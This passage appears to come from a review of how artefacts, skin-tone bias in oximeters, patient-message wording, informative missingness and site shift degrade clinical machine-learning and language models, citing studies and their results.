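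The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Sweat or a loose electrode disturbs the contact, movement makes the baseline wander, and the patient's muscles add their own electrical activity.

Movement can make a regular heartbeat look irregular in a recording. If a heart beats steadily once a second, a false peak halfway between two beats makes the software record two intervals of 0.5 seconds, and a hidden beat makes it record one interval of 2 seconds. Irregular intervals are the main sign of atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that increases the risk of stroke.

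Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, measured how much harm these artefacts do to two detectors. One was a convolutional neural network that took 25 seconds of raw photoplethysmogram (PPG) signal as input. The other found the pulses, calculated seven measures of irregularity from the intervals between them, and passed these to a small neural network along with a signal-quality index, the share of the signal in which the pulses look normal. Both were trained on wrist recordings from 34 patients in cardiac rehabilitation.

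For the test, the researchers simulated 10,000 signals with atrial fibrillation and 10,000 without. They added four types of artefact to each signal, lasting 4, 8 or 12 seconds, which made 260,000 signals in all. A device shifting on the skin often caused disturbances about ten times as large as a normal pulse. Forearm movement made the baseline drift, hand movement caused smaller and briefer disturbances, and poor contact interrupted the signal. The table shows the results for 12-second artefacts. Specificity is the share of signals without atrial fibrillation that the detector does not flag.

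| Artefact | Sensitivity, neural network on the signal | Specificity, neural network on the signal | Sensitivity, detector using intervals | Specificity, detector using intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Device displacement | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Forearm movement | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Hand movement | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Poor contact | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

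Displacement impaired the detection of atrial fibrillation most, but poor contact caused the most false alarms in the interval-based detector, which flagged 27% of the signals without atrial fibrillation instead of 6%. As artefacts got longer, this detector got steadily worse, while the network that worked on the signal lost accuracy abruptly with any artefact and then changed little. A single figure for "robustness to noise" would hide these differences between artefacts and between detectors.

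Preprocessing can cause some of the damage. Many programs rescale each signal to run from 0 to 1, so an artefact ten times as high as the pulses squeezes them into a tenth of the range. Sološenko and colleagues scaled by the mean and standard deviation to reduce this effect, but displacement still did the most harm.

### When a second sensor helps

An artefact should matter less if another sensor is still working. *Sleep Apnea Detection on a Wireless Multimodal Wearable Device Without Oxygen Flow* (Luszczynski, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real overnight recordings from 384 adults. The adults wore a device that records ECG and movement on the chest and PPG on a finger, while a sleep laboratory monitored them with standard equipment. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow. In the 57 test patients, the model's predicted number of these episodes per hour correlated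 closely with the laboratory's count (0.95).

The researchers also split the second-by-second results by signal quality. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.0% when the ECG and PPG were both good, 79.0% when the ECG was poor and 68.2% when the PPG was poor. Specificity was 96.6% with good signals and 97.7% with poor PPG, so sensitivity must have fallen from about 69% to about 39%.

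Luszczynski and colleagues describe performance as remaining considerably high when signals fail, but their model missed most of the seconds with apnoea when the PPG was poor. Their weighted F1 score, an overall measure of accuracy, fell only from 94.8 to 94.2 because more than 90% of the seconds contained no apnoea and the model still classified nearly all of those correctly. The hourly counts could stay accurate because, by the study's figures, the PPG was poor for only about 5% of the time asleep. They might be much less accurate for a patient whose finger sensor was loose all night.

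A model that combines two sensors should also give less weight to whichever one is getting worse. Krishnan and Janakiraman (2026) tested this in *CardioFusion-AI*. They simulated 8-second pairs of ECG and PPG signals with a known heart rate, corrupted each signal at one of three levels, and in some pairs replaced one signal with noise, as if the sensor had come off. They trained eight designs to estimate the heart rate. Two designs had an adaptive gate, a small network that sets the weight of each sensor separately for each pair. One gate also received a signal-quality index.

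When the ECG was missing, both gates gave more than 98% of the weight to the PPG. When the ECG was present, severe corruption hardly changed its weight, which stayed at 74% in the gate without the index and 98% in the gate with it. Even with nearly all the weight on the PPG, the gate with the index had an average error of 4.4 beats per minute when the ECG was missing, compared with 1.5 for a model that had only ever used PPG. Krishnan and Janakiraman suspect that the gated model had learned too little from the PPG because it mostly relied on the ECG during training.

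The corruption may have been too mild to test the gates properly. The quality index dropped only from 0.99 to 0.95 between clean and severely corrupted ECGs. The model that used only ECG had an average error of 1.9 beats per minute when both signals were clean and 1.5 when the ECG was corrupted, so reacting to the corruption would have brought little benefit. With only five training runs per design, none of the planned comparisons between designs was statistically significant.

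### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Pulse oximeters have a more persistent error, which is that they tend to read too high in people with dark skin. They shine red and infrared light through the finger and estimate oxygen saturation from how strongly the pulsing blood absorbs each, but melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of the light too.

*Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) compares oximeter readings with oxygen saturation measured in arterial blood, which is more exact. Occult hypoxaemia, in which the oximeter shows at least 90% but arterial saturation is below 90%, occurred in 6.6% of observations in people with light skin, 6.2% in people with medium skin and 18.9% in people with dark skin. The oximeters agreed acceptably with the blood samples on average, so checking only the average would have missed the problem.

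This error passes into the predictions of any model that uses oxygen saturation. Suppose a ward model subtracts 0.15 from the log-odds of deterioration for each extra percentage point of saturation. If the oximeter reads 3 points too high, the log-odds fall by 0.45, and a patient whose predicted risk should be 10% gets 6.6%. If most of a hospital's patients have light skin, the model can look well calibrated overall while underestimating risk for patients with dark skin. The size of the effect depends on how heavily the model relies on saturation compared with inputs that skin colour should not affect, such as respiratory rate.

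*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) argues that subtracting each group's average error is insufficient because the errors of Black and white patients differ in spread as well as in average. The correction removes the offset but leaves the extra noise, which still harms AUROC and calibration. Race is also a crude substitute for skin colour, which the authors want future studies to measure directly.

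The error can also be in the outcome measurements. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model that estimates oxygen saturation from breathing, with oximeter readings as the correct answers. Those readings were higher on average in Black people than in white people, while the model's estimates differed less between the two groups. The authors see this smaller difference as a reduction in bias, which it may well be, but confirming that would require arterial blood samples.

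The evidence that skin tone affects wrist devices is mixed. Most use green light, which melanin absorbs strongly. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) cites several studies that found larger heart-rate errors in darker skin, and one study of six commercial devices that found no significant effect. It concludes that bias in cuffless blood pressure readings is plausible but undemonstrated. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) tries to predict skin type from the PPG signals of 823 people. The best method was right 55% of the time, which the guide takes as confirmation that the signals depend on skin tone. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often always guessing the most common skin type would be right.

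### Poor photographs in the clinic

Blur and bad lighting remove detail from an image. This matters a great deal in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, because its earliest signs are tiny red dots. A photograph may be blurred because the patient moved, or dark because the room was too bright for the pupil to open fully.

In the best-known field study, published in 2020, Beede and colleagues at Google observed a retinal screening model in eleven clinics in Thailand. The model had matched specialists' performance on past images, and its developers had designed it to reject poor-quality photographs. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Nurses often worked in rooms that they could not darken, and some of the rejected images looked readable to them. Patients without a result had to see a specialist elsewhere, which for some meant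 a long journey and time off work. The rejections probably prevented some wrong results, but the earlier accuracy figures had not shown that so many images would produce no result.

Some image noise comes from sources specific to a hospital, such as its scanner model or how it stains tissue samples, and these sources are part of site shift.

### Typing errors and tone in patient messages

Some errors in clinical text leave the meaning clear to a human reader, such as a patient's misspelling of "hypertension" as "hypertenson", while others change it. If a transcription program writes "hypotension" instead of "hypertension", the note reports low blood pressure instead of high, and a model that interprets the note correctly will be misled. Experiments on language models have mainly tested harmless changes, which should not affect the answer. They can affect it because a language model splits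 text into short pieces, called tokens, and a misspelling or an extra space changes the pieces.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 147 health posts from Reddit and 61 cases of cancer patients with questions. The nine kinds of change included typos, extra spaces, capital letters, a different gender, and a more uncertain or colourful tone. Four language models, including GPT-4, then decided whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or have a test or referral.

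Advice about managing at home changed 7.0 percentage points more often when the text contained typing errors, and 6.4 points more often when it contained extra spaces. The effects on advice about visits were smaller, at 3.1 and 0.9 points. Colourful language had the largest effect on advice about managing at home, at 12.9 points. Gourabathina and colleagues found about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients when the text contained extra spaces.

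The way a case is written also affects people's answers. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), by Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 36 medical students and four language models answered the same three questions about 800 case descriptions. The models' answers changed more than the students' when gender or tone was altered, while the students' answers changed more when a language model had rewritten the case as a conversation or a summary. With these rewritten cases, the students recommended fewer tests and more care at home.

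In a larger test, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten practising physicians, using more than 226,000 answers from the models and 7,356 judgements from the physicians. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority vote 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the patient's message had a colourful tone, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B.

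The rewriting might have changed the medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. The average change in accuracy was then +0.8 points for physicians, −3.6 for GPT-4o and −13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. Selecting cases this way almost guarantees that the physicians look stable, so comparing them with the models is somewhat unfair. The models' drops, and the differences between them, are still informative. MedGemma-27B, which had the lowest accuracy on unaltered cases, lost only 1.3 points. All five models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and the test did not include typing errors, so it does not show how current models handle such errors.

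### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to check the signal before the model uses it. Krishnan and Janakiraman give an example with real fetal ECGs. Their software detected heartbeats with an average F1 score of 0.95 out of 1 in recordings taken directly from the fetus. In the much noisier recordings from the mother's abdomen, the score was between 0.19 and 0.34 without a quality check. Accuracy was higher in recordings where more of the signal passed the quality check, although there were only five recordings.

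A strict check discards a lot of data. Sološenko and colleagues cite an earlier finding that nearly a third of the PPG signals recorded at night from resting people were too poor to interpret. The discarded readings are unlikely to come from a random selection of patients, because restless, shivering or very ill patients produce more artefacts. These may be the patients it is most important for a ward model to catch. Each discarded reading also becomes a missing value that the model has to handle.

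A model that gives no result for some patients can look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and the model gives a result for 70 of them and detects 63. Its sensitivity is 90% among the 70 with a result but 63% among all 100. An evaluation should report both figures, along with what happened to the patients who got no result. In screening, staff can often take another photograph or arrange an ECG, but in intensive care there may not be time.

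Conformal prediction is one way to decide when a model should withhold a prediction. In the atrial fibrillation study, the researchers ran each detector on clean signals and recorded how far its outputs were from the known answers. For each new signal, the method keeps every answer that would be consistent with errors of the usual size. The detector reports an answer if exactly one is kept, and makes no decision if both or neither are kept. At a coverage of 90%, the true answer should be among those kept for 90% of signals.

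With the interval-based detector, this removed 36% to 64% of the false alarms, depending on the artefact. But 26% to 34% of signals with a 12-second artefact got no decision, compared with 7% of clean signals. With the other detector, the method removed only 6% to 12% of false alarms. Under displacement, this detector missed 60% of atrial fibrillation at the ordinary threshold, yet conformal prediction, which is supposed to reveal such errors, marked only 6% of the detector's outputs as uncertain. The 90% guarantee did not apply because it requires new signals to resemble the calibration signals, which contained no artefacts.

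The result also depends on the chosen coverage. When Sološenko and colleagues raised coverage from 90% to 95%, the network that worked directly on the signal left 27% of clean signals without a decision, up from 3%, while the interval-based detector left 2%, down from 7%. A hospital would need to test this setting on its own signals.

Other uncertainty estimates have done better. In *Hybrid Modeling of Photoplethysmography for Non-invasive Monitoring of Cardiovascular Parameters*, Palumbo, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2025) use a finger PPG signal to estimate how much blood the heart pumps. Their model generates many plausible arterial pressure curves for the signal and makes estimates from each. The spread of the estimates tracked signal quality. Generating many estimates takes more computing time, and staff can treat a wide spread only as a reason to be careful, because it does not give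 them the right value.

Developers can also train a model on corrupted data. In *CardioFusion-AI*, the training signals had the same types and levels of corruption as the test signals, which may be why moderate corruption did so little harm. But training on noisy data doesn't protect against every artefact. Sološenko and colleagues excluded no training signals for poor quality, and the patients were exercising, yet displacement still more than halved one detector's sensitivity. Training on noise can also harm calibration when the input is clean, as happened with the noisy blood analyser.

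### Which kinds of noise researchers study

Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 274 publications found in a search up to March 2023. They found that researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to any of eight things: disturbed inputs, missing data, wrong labels, rare outcomes, the choice of features, the choice of model, new settings and deliberate attacks. Many publications covered several combinations of medical field, data, model and type of robustness, so the reviewers counted 526 combinations in total.

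Disturbed inputs were the most common topic, with 142 of the 526 combinations (27%). Images were involved in 167 combinations, but physiological signals such as ECG and PPG in only 41. Only 14 involved several data types at once, which a wearable or a ward model may well use. Clinical text was rare enough to be grouped under "other". Nearly half of the combinations came from gynaecology, lung medicine and neurology, which Balendran and colleagues attribute to freely available data sets, such as one with 108,948 chest X-rays. Researchers seem to have chosen topics based more on the available data than on where models are likely to fail.

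Adversarial attacks were the topic in 22% of the image combinations. In these attacks, someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the model's answer. The reviewers note that such attacks do not occur in ordinary care. Their search terms included "robust", "noise" and "perturbation" but not "stability" or "reliability", so they may have missed relevant work. The review also predates almost all research on the robustness of medical language models.

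*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) covers that later research and reports a similar pattern. Only 11 of 33 studies used tests that resembled something a clinician might plausibly ask. Another 19 had none, and 15 of those relied on deception, such as instructions hidden in an image.

### Does artificial corruption predict real failures?

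The main argument for corrupting signals artificially is that researchers can test the same signal with and without an artefact, so nothing else can explain a difference in the result. Real recordings rarely allow this. In the sleep study, the seconds with a poor PPG signal came from different moments than the clean ones, and perhaps mostly from a few restless patients, whose apnoea may have been harder to detect anyway. Haque, Elhabian and Pettine (2026), in *Timesynth*, add that nobody can repeat the onset of a real arrhythmia or move it to another point in a recording.

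Controlled tests also let researchers vary the amount of noise. Haque and colleagues trained 11 forecasting models on clean simulated signals and tested how well the models kept the timing of the rhythm when the input was noisy. On the most complex signals, PatchTST did best under mild noise, but its advantage over a simple linear model practically disappeared under the heaviest noise. Versions of another model, MICN, kept a small advantage throughout. A test with only one level of noise could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

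The main argument against simulating artefacts is that simulated artefacts are unrelated to the patient's condition. In the atrial fibrillation study, each artefact began at the same point in the signal, whether or not the rhythm was normal. On a ward, a confused patient pulls at the sensor, and a patient in shock has cold fingers and a weak pulse signal. These artefacts are related to the outcome, so they are a differential error. A model may learn to use a poor signal as a warning sign, and testing with randomly placed artefacts cannot detect this. Sološenko and colleagues also acknowledge that they left out disturbances from within the body, such as the effects of breathing, temperature and stress on blood vessels.

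Simulated artefacts are more convincing when they are based on measurements, as in that study, than when researchers just add random noise. Results from simulated and real signals also show some agreement. The network that worked directly on the signal lost far more sensitivity than specificity under simulated artefacts, and the sleep model did the same when its real PPG signal was poor, although the tasks and models were different. A direct test would rank the same models on simulated artefacts and then on real recordings of the same kind, using a second, undisturbed sensor to establish the correct answer. If the rankings agreed, developers could rely on simulation to choose between models, but they would still need real recordings to learn how often each artefact occurs.

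## Missing, late and differently timed measurements

Some gaps in a patient's record come from readings that the software discarded, but many exist because nobody ordered the test. Staff tend to measure more often when a patient worries them, so the observation pattern (whether, when and how often staff take a measurement) is evidence about the patient, separate from the values themselves. Statisticians call this informative missingness. A model that uses the pattern is often more accurate at the hospital that supplied its training data, but the pattern depends on local routines, which differ between hospitals.

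### What the timing of a blood test reveals

The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospital staff usually collect routine blood samples in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A lactate test ordered at 3 a.m., outside that routine, probably means that someone is worried. According to the review, the time of day of a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. These patterns are also easy to mistake for biology. Researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the glucose readings of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work showed that at least part of it arose because staff sampled the sicker patients more often.

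Sicker patients also have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) reports how often lactate results were missing in its training data from one emergency department. Among patients without sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 51% had no lactate result, compared with 1% of patients with sepsis. On these patients, a model given only whether a result existed, and not its value, would have an AUROC of about 0.75.

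### How a local habit becomes a predicted risk

Developers often give a model this information deliberately, as a yes/no input for "lactate missing", a count of tests or the time since the last one. It can also enter the model through the rules for filling gaps. For example, eCARTv5 has a 24-hour limit on lactate, so its score partly depends on whether a doctor has repeated the test.

Suppose 5% of the patients on a ward deteriorate, and doctors order a lactate test for 60% of those patients and 20% of the others. A model whose only input is whether a patient has a lactate result would learn a risk of 13.6% for patients with one and 2.6% for patients without. Its AUROC would be 0.70, and both risks would be correct at this hospital.

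A second hospital measures lactate in everybody on admission. Its deterioration rate is also 5%, but the model predicts a 13.6% risk for every patient, giving an AUROC of 0.5 and a calibration intercept of −1.1. At a third hospital, doctors select patients for testing as they do at the first, but the laboratory is slow and no result has arrived when the model runs. The model therefore predicts a 2.6% risk for everyone, including the patients the doctors are most worried about, and the calibration intercept is +0.7. These errors can occur even if every lactate value at all three hospitals is accurate, so a better analyser would not prevent them.

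A real model has many other inputs, which soften the effect, but it still relies on the same assumption. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) states that a missing-value input works only as long as the reasons for missing values stay the same. The paper gives the example of a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for each routine check as part of their performance reviews. After that change, a ticked box is no longer good evidence that a nurse thought the patient needed checking.

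### One hospital's habits tested in 204 others

In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) tried to separate the value of observation patterns from that of the measurements. The models predicted whether intensive care patients would die in hospital, using data from their first 48 hours. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients from one institution, then tested them on 21,682 later patients from the same institution and on 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals in the eICU database.

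The models had three nested sets of inputs:

- **Latest values** (about 40 inputs): mainly the most recent measurement of each variable.
- **Trajectories** (about 325): all of the above, plus summaries of how severe, how variable and how fast-changing the measurements were.
- **Observation patterns** (about 500): all of the above, plus how often and when staff took the measurements.

Pike's main measure was log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. A model that gave everyone in the eICU test the average risk of 12.3% would score about 0.37.

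| Inputs | AUROC, same institution | AUROC, 204 other hospitals | Log loss, same institution | Log loss, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.298 | 0.309 |
| Trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 | 0.284 | 0.294 |
| Observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.279 | 0.295 |

Trajectories improved predictions both at the home institution and elsewhere. Adding observation patterns improved them further at the home institution but brought no clear gain elsewhere, where log loss rose by 0.001 (95% interval −0.001 to +0.004). When Pike weighted every hospital equally instead of every patient, adding the patterns made predictions slightly worse, raising log loss by 0.003 (0.0004 to 0.006). The patterns helped in 48% of the hospitals, so a hospital adopting such a model could do little better than guess whether it would benefit from them.

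Pike also retrained the models on 30 bootstrap samples of the original patients. Trajectories beat latest values in the new hospitals all 30 times, while observation patterns beat trajectories only 11 times.

These differences are small. All three models, including the one that used mainly the latest values, lost 0.05 to 0.06 AUROC in the new hospitals, so observation patterns cannot be the main reason for the drop.

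### The same number of measurements at different times

The patterns mattered much more when Pike changed the timing of the measurements. In one experiment on the eICU patients, Pike gave the models only a quarter of each patient's measurements, either chosen at random, taken mostly from the latest ones, or spread across the 48 hours. The number per patient stayed the same, so only the timing and the particular readings differed.

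Measurements spread across the 48 hours gave a lower log loss than a random quarter, by 0.007 for the trajectory model and by 0.043 for the model with observation patterns. Pike concludes that the second model depends heavily on how recent the measurements are, how they are spaced and how much of the 48 hours they cover.

Another experiment removed all measurements from the last 12 hours, much as if laboratory results had stopped reaching the record. Compared with removing the same number of measurements at random, this raised log loss by 0.007 for the trajectory model and 0.032 for the model with observation patterns. The latter increase is more than five times the 0.006 improvement that the patterns had provided at the home institution. At a hospital where results often arrive late, including observation patterns could therefore worsen predictions far more than it improves them.

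### Models trained on many hospitals

Observation patterns did help in the eICU hospitals when Pike trained new models on eICU patients, lowering log loss by 0.004 (0.003 to 0.005). "Locally trained" here means trained on data from the same database. Pike trained the models on some eICU hospitals and tested them on others, so the gain carried over to hospitals not used in training.

Observation patterns also improved models trained on eICU patients and tested at the original institution, even when Pike cut the training data to 7,762 patients. By contrast, adding the original institution's later patients to the original training data brought no clear gain in eICU. Pike suggests that varied measurement habits in the training data may matter more than the number of patients. In data from many hospitals, a habit peculiar to one is a less reliable guide, so training should favour patterns that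 hold across most of them.

A model can also relearn observation patterns after measurements become scarcer. With half of the measurements removed, these patterns no longer clearly improved the eICU models, and with three quarters removed they made the models worse. Retraining on equally sparse records restored a gain of about 0.004 in both cases. But the retrained models did worse on complete records, by 0.004 and 0.018 respectively, so training on sparse data does not make a model safe in all conditions.

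Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without retraining the model, was enough when half the measurements were missing, but not when the last 12 hours were missing. In that case, the model with observation patterns still had a log loss 0.008 higher than the trajectory model after recalibration.

Pike's study is a retrospective preprint by a single author. The two databases differ in their patients, treatments and definitions as well as in measurement habits, so the advantage of training on eICU may not come from the variety of hospitals. Pike left out the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of consciousness, because the databases recorded it too differently, and left out ventilation for a similar reason. Pike later added the reverse transfer and the adaptation tests to the original plan. The study included only patients who were still in intensive care after 48 hours, so it excluded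 those who died or recovered quickly.

The timing experiments also share a weakness with simulated artefacts, because the gaps were unrelated to the patient's condition. In practice, staff skip measurements that seem unnecessary, and laboratory delays may be worst on the busiest nights, so models could lose more or less accuracy in a real hospital than they did in these experiments.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different habits

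Two models can be equally accurate but depend on observation patterns to very different degrees. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in new conditions. Underspecification is a form of refit instability, and it may stay hidden until conditions change.

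One of their case studies used Tomašev and colleagues' 2019 model, which predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, which staff usually measure in the morning as part of a broad set of tests. Patients who need closer monitoring have extra samples taken at other times, often for fewer tests. The time of a creatinine measurement and the tests done with it are therefore clues to how worried the staff are.

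D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using three types of recurrent network (a neural network that processes a record step by step) and five random seeds for each. On ordinary test data, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The researchers then altered the test data in two steps:

1. They shifted all of a patient's timestamps by a fixed amount, so that a morning sample might appear to come from the evening.
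2. They also removed all blood tests except a basic set of seven, which includes creatinine.

The scores got worse and spread further apart, especially after both changes. The predicted risks changed far more for one network than for another that differed only in its random seed. Both networks' predicted risks crossed their alert thresholds for some patients, but mostly at different moments. Ordinary test results would have given a hospital no reason to prefer either network.

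Even an ideal model might have lost some accuracy on the altered records, because kidney function varies somewhat over the day and the removed tests contained real information about the patients. But that cannot explain why near-identical networks made different predictions for those records. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without any timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test data, which suggests that this model did not need the time of day.

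Researchers compared ten models that detect diabetic retinopathy and differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage. The models' AUROCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two of the models had nearly the same calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

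### Patients whom nobody tested

Observation patterns can also distort a model that has no timing inputs, because developers often have to build it using only patients who had a particular test. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) shows that whether this causes bias depends on why the doctors ordered the test.

Suppose doctors order a lactate test based only on a patient's age and heart rate, and a model built on the tested patients includes both. The tested patients are older and have faster heart rates, but an untested patient of the same age and heart rate has the same risk as a tested one. The model therefore remains correct for both groups, however strongly doctors select on age and heart rate. If doctors also respond to something the model lacks, such as grey, clammy skin, then of two patients with identical inputs, the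 tested one is likely to be sicker. The model will then overestimate the untested patient's risk.

Delord compared intensive care patients with and without a lactate result from the first 24 hours, using 11,362 stays, of which 50.6% had a result. In-hospital mortality was 18.4% among the tested patients and 10.3% among the untested. A model built on the tested patients from routine inputs, such as age, heart rate and basic blood tests, predicted an average risk of 12.3% for the untested patients. Differences in the routine inputs therefore accounted for about 6 of the 8 percentage points between the groups. The model overestimated the untested patients' risk by the remaining 1.95 points (95% interval 0.75 to 3.17), about a fifth of their actual mortality.

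A common remedy is imputation, which replaces a missing value with a plausible one. Delord estimated each missing lactate from the patient's other inputs, using the relationship among tested patients, and ran a model that included lactate. The overestimate was 2.00 points, practically unchanged. The imputed values had the same bias because they were based on patients whom doctors had been worried enough to test. Imputation also made the bias harder to notice, because every patient now appeared to have a lactate result.

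Delord proposes checks that a hospital can run on its own records:

1. Test whether the model's existing inputs predict who gets the test. If they do, doctors are selecting patients, but this alone does no harm.
2. Test whether other signs of illness predict it as well, after accounting for those inputs. Here mechanical ventilation and arterial blood sampling did, strongly.
3. Among tested patients, check whether the result improves the prediction of the outcome.
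4. Apply a model with only the routine inputs, built on tested patients, to the untested ones, and compare the predicted with the observed risk.

The last check measures the bias directly. If it finds bias, Delord recommends recalibrating separately for tested and untested patients, because a single correction cannot fix errors that differ between the two groups. Separate recalibration addresses the average risk in each group. Delord did not examine its effect on AUROC or on calibration at different levels of risk.

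### Remove the patterns or relearn them

Prasad and colleagues argue for removing observation patterns on safety grounds. Early warning is most useful for patients whose doctors do not yet suspect the illness, but these patients have not had the relevant tests. If a model treats a missing test as a sign of low risk, the doctor may feel reassured and delay the test further. Prasad and colleagues call this an awareness deadlock, and argue that in this situation the model is worse than having no model. They cite a review of 107 prediction algorithms, none of which had accounted for informative observations.

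Their alternative predicts sepsis on arrival in the emergency department, before anyone has ordered tests. It uses only age, sex and first vital signs, which staff record for nearly everyone. Its AUROC was 0.77 on held-out patients at the original hospital and between 0.74 and 0.79 at four hospitals. Adding three yes/no questions and an indicator of serious existing illness raised the AUROC to 0.83 at the original hospital and to between 0.78 and 0.83 at the four hospitals.

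Accuracy held up well across the hospitals, although the validation included only 784 patients. Reviewers answered the three questions afterwards from the patients' notes, so it is not yet known whether busy triage nurses would answer them as well. Prasad and colleagues describe the simpler model's performance as middling.

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, take the opposite view. They argue that developers discard observation patterns hoping this will help a model transfer, without evidence that it does. They tested this on 31,692 intensive care patients at one hospital, using the difference between weekdays and weekends as a natural experiment. For each of seven methods, they trained one model on weekday patients and another on the same number of weekend patients, then tested both on other weekend patients. The larger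 the gap in performance between the two models, the worse the method transfers.

Jeanselme and colleagues measured accuracy with the C-index, which extends the AUROC to survival times. The average gap was 0.016 for a network that ignored timing and 0.011 for one that had the time between tests and missing-value indicators as inputs. Their own method, which also learns to predict which tests will come next and when, had a gap of 0.011 too. But another method that uses timing had the largest gap, 0.020. The standard deviations were about 0.01, as large as most of the differences, so the methods cannot be ranked from this experiment. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that ignoring timing makes a model transfer better.

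The evidence for both positions is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because Pike's original training data, Jeanselme and colleagues' patients and Delord's example all come from successive versions of one Boston hospital's database. Changing from weekdays to weekends is also a milder shift than moving to another hospital.

Removal is also difficult. A developer can delete the timestamps and test counts, but a lactate value still exists only for patients whose doctors ordered one, and Delord's result shows that imputation does not solve this. Complete removal means excluding every test that doctors order selectively, as Prasad and colleagues did, which also discards a lot of real information about the patient.

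Whether to use measurement patterns should probably depend on what the model is for. A model meant to alert doctors to an illness they have not suspected should not depend on tests they order only once they suspect it, even if avoiding them makes it somewhat less accurate. The case for using the patterns is stronger in intensive care, where staff already watch every patient closely, provided that developers train the model on data from many hospitals and test it on late and incomplete records.

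As a compromise, Pike combined the predictions of the trajectory model and the model with observation patterns, fitting the weights on separate eICU patients. The weight on the model with observation patterns was 0.50 with complete records, 0.26 with half of the measurements and 0.09 with a quarter. The combination had a lower log loss than the recalibrated observation-pattern model alone. A hospital could use a similar rule to rely less on observation patterns when data stop arriving, though it would have to detect the interruption first.

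Each site will probably have to relearn the patterns more than once. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* warns that doctors may change their decisions in response to a model, which would also change which data are missing. For example, if a model's alert prompts doctors to order lactate tests, its next version will train on records in which some tests were ordered because of the alert rather than a doctor's own concern.

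## Why the same model behaves differently in another hospital

Besides measuring differently, hospitals have different patients, scanners and treatments, and they may define the outcome differently. Doctors noticed early that such differences could make a model fail. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model for diagnosing disease from symptoms, and it failed on patients from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall then found similar failures across three sites, which they attributed to differences in how often particular symptoms and diseases occurred together.

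### Five kinds of site shift

Statisticians describe a hospital's patients by a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of the inputs X and the recorded outcome Y. It splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

A prediction model estimates P(Y | X), read as "Y given X", which is the risk among patients with particular inputs. Site shift is any difference in P(X, Y) between hospitals, and its causes fall into five main kinds.

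A case-mix shift is a difference in P(X) that comes from the patients themselves, while P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose a second hospital admits older patients, but an 80-year-old with a given heart rate and lactate is as likely to deteriorate there as at the first hospital. A model that predicts the correct risk for each patient at the first hospital stays calibrated at the second, though the new case mix alone can lower its AUROC.

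In a prevalence shift, P(Y) differs and P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose pneumonia looks the same on chest X-rays at two hospitals, but 5% of the patients at one have it and 20% at the other. By Bayes' rule, every patient's log-odds are higher at the second hospital by the same amount:

log(0.20 / 0.80) − log(0.05 / 0.95) = 1.56

A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has an actual risk of about 35% at the other hospital. The AUROC and the calibration slope do not change, so adding 1.56 to the model's log-odds completely corrects the miscalibration.

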